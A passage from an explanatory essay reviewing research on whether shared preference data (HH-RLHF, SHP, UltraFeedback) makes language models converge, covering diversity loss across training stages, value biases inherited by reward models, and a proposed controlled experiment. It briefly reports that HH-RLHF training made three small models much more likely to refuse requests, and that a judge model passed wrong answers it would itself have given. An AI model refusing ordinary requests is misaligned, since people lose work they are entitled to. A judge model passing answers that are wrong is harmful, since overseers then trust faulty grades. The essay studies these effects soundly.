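| Identifies who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Because several people judged the same prompts, researchers can see where they disagreed. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, enough to learn something about individual preferences. Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each person to estimate how much that person cared about particular features, which improved their predictions of the person's other choices.

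One model wrote the dataset's candidate responses, so they vary only in ways the model associates with "diverse values". The annotators came from five countries and can't represent everyone else.

### Other reasons for models to be alike

Pretraining is an alternative explanation, since language models learn from much of the same text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the similarity of each model's answers after every stage of training for two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO made them only modestly more so.

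The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. For four of the topics, including time, one image was still clearly the most common in the model's writing. Adding one example that used this image raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. But adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. The model started using the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers included five to seven copies of it.

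This is good evidence that some of the models' favourite metaphors come from pretraining. That would also explain why commercial and open models both tend to compare time to a river, even though commercial models aren't known to be trained on public preference data. But metaphors are a special case, and a model's favourite image for time is little help in predicting when it will refuse a request.

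Fine-tuning data matters too, especially when a few models write most of it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of Olmo 3 through the same three stages with different data. The "Think" version learned from reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" version's fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The table shows the change in the variety of meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

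| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

Models that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the variety, so pretraining alone doesn't make answers this uniform. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Judges preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, even though theirs were more alike.

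However, two models could each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other completely, so low variety within models doesn't show that they are alike. Imitation makes different models alike only if they copy the same teachers or similar ones. There is evidence that models pick up a teacher's stance. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on WildChat, whose answers come from ChatGPT, and on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised a Llama model's rate of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca hardly changed that rate but raised support by 15 points.

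AI feedback could also spread a standard, though the evidence is less direct. The Instruct version's DPO data included pairs judged by GPT models, and DPO reduced its variety much more than Think's. But Think had little variety left by then, so Karouzos and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the judge. There is still a plausible mechanism. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Models trained on such a judge's labels would learn its errors, and many developers have used GPT-4 as a judge.

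Reward models also inherit values from the language models they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

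When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as they added preference pairs, but it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. Even then, Qwen still differed from the other two. One-word answers are an artificial test, but this inheritance from the base model complicates the idea that shared data created a common standard. Models built on Llama can resemble one another whatever preference data their developers use, while models from different families remain different even when they share that data.

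### When different models get the same preference data

Shared preference data can still produce shared behaviour. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on HH-RLHF, and all three became much more likely to refuse. One would expect the strongest effect on refusal, since it is the clearest lesson in the red-team pairs.

Values seem to change less. Bhatia and colleagues ran preference training on their fine-tuned models with HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then tested them with 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. They report minimal changes in the models' stances. The stances did stay much the same with HH-RLHF, but the description is a little too strong for UltraFeedback, where two of the three training methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

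The likely reason is that the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. When the researchers made new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO raised support on immigration by as much as 53 points. So preference training can change a model's values, but only if the candidate answers take different stances, as Zhang and colleagues also found. If HH-RLHF's pairs hardly differ in stance, the dataset can't have given many models a common set of political opinions.

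*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied politeness instead. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using either DPO or PPO, which gave eight combinations. Each model then chose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

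HH-RLHF moved both models towards kindness and UltraFeedback moved them towards informativeness, but Qwen remained more informative than Llama with either dataset. Training on the same data did not make the two models converge, and the starting model mattered more than the dataset. Each company had already post-trained its model, however, so the remaining difference may not come only from pretraining.

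The one exception was under PPO, where all four combinations of model and dataset ended at a similar value on one measure, the balance a speaker wants to appear to strike between being informative and being kind. All four used ArmoRM as the reward model, which was itself trained partly on both datasets. This fits the idea that a shared reward model makes different models more alike, but the other measures did not converge in the same way.

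On current evidence, models resemble one another, and HH-RLHF can make different models refuse in similar ways. But there is little evidence that HH-RLHF or SHP caused their broader similarity.

### The missing experiment

Several studies nearly isolate the effect of preference data, but none compares the resulting models' answers with one another across a range of datasets that includes SHP.

| Study | Starting models | Preference data | What it measured |
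|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 1 | 14 datasets, including HH-RLHF and SHP-2 | Benchmark scores |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 3 | Three versions of HH-RLHF | Refusals and toxic language |
| Bhatia and colleagues | 4 | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and artificial pairs | Stances on public issues |
| Murthy and colleagues | 2 | HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback | Trade-offs in polite speech |

A better test would start with one pretrained model and fine-tune it on a small set of examples written by people, so that it doesn't first learn to imitate a commercial model. Researchers would then run DPO on copies of this model, giving each copy the same number of pairs from HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback, Community Alignment or a mixture. They would repeat each run with different random seeds to see how much models vary by chance. All the copies would then answer the same open-ended prompts and questions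 about values.

Doing this with several pretrained models would make it possible to separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model:

$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{same dataset}} - \bar{s}_{\text{different datasets}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between the answers of two models that started from different pretrained models. If it is 0.78 for pairs that share a preference dataset and 0.75 for pairs that don't, $D$ is 0.03, and sharing the data has made the models slightly more alike. If $D$ is close to zero, the resemblance must come from something else, such as the prompts, the pretraining text or the fine-tuning examples. The same calculation would work for refusals, jokes or expressions of doubt, where a dataset may have a clear effect that doesn't show up in an overall similarity score.

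Training a model on HH-RLHF and SHP together would test whether their conflicting preferences cancel out or whether the model learns both and applies one or the other depending on the prompt. If they cancel out, the model should joke about as often as it did before preference training, whatever the style of the prompt.
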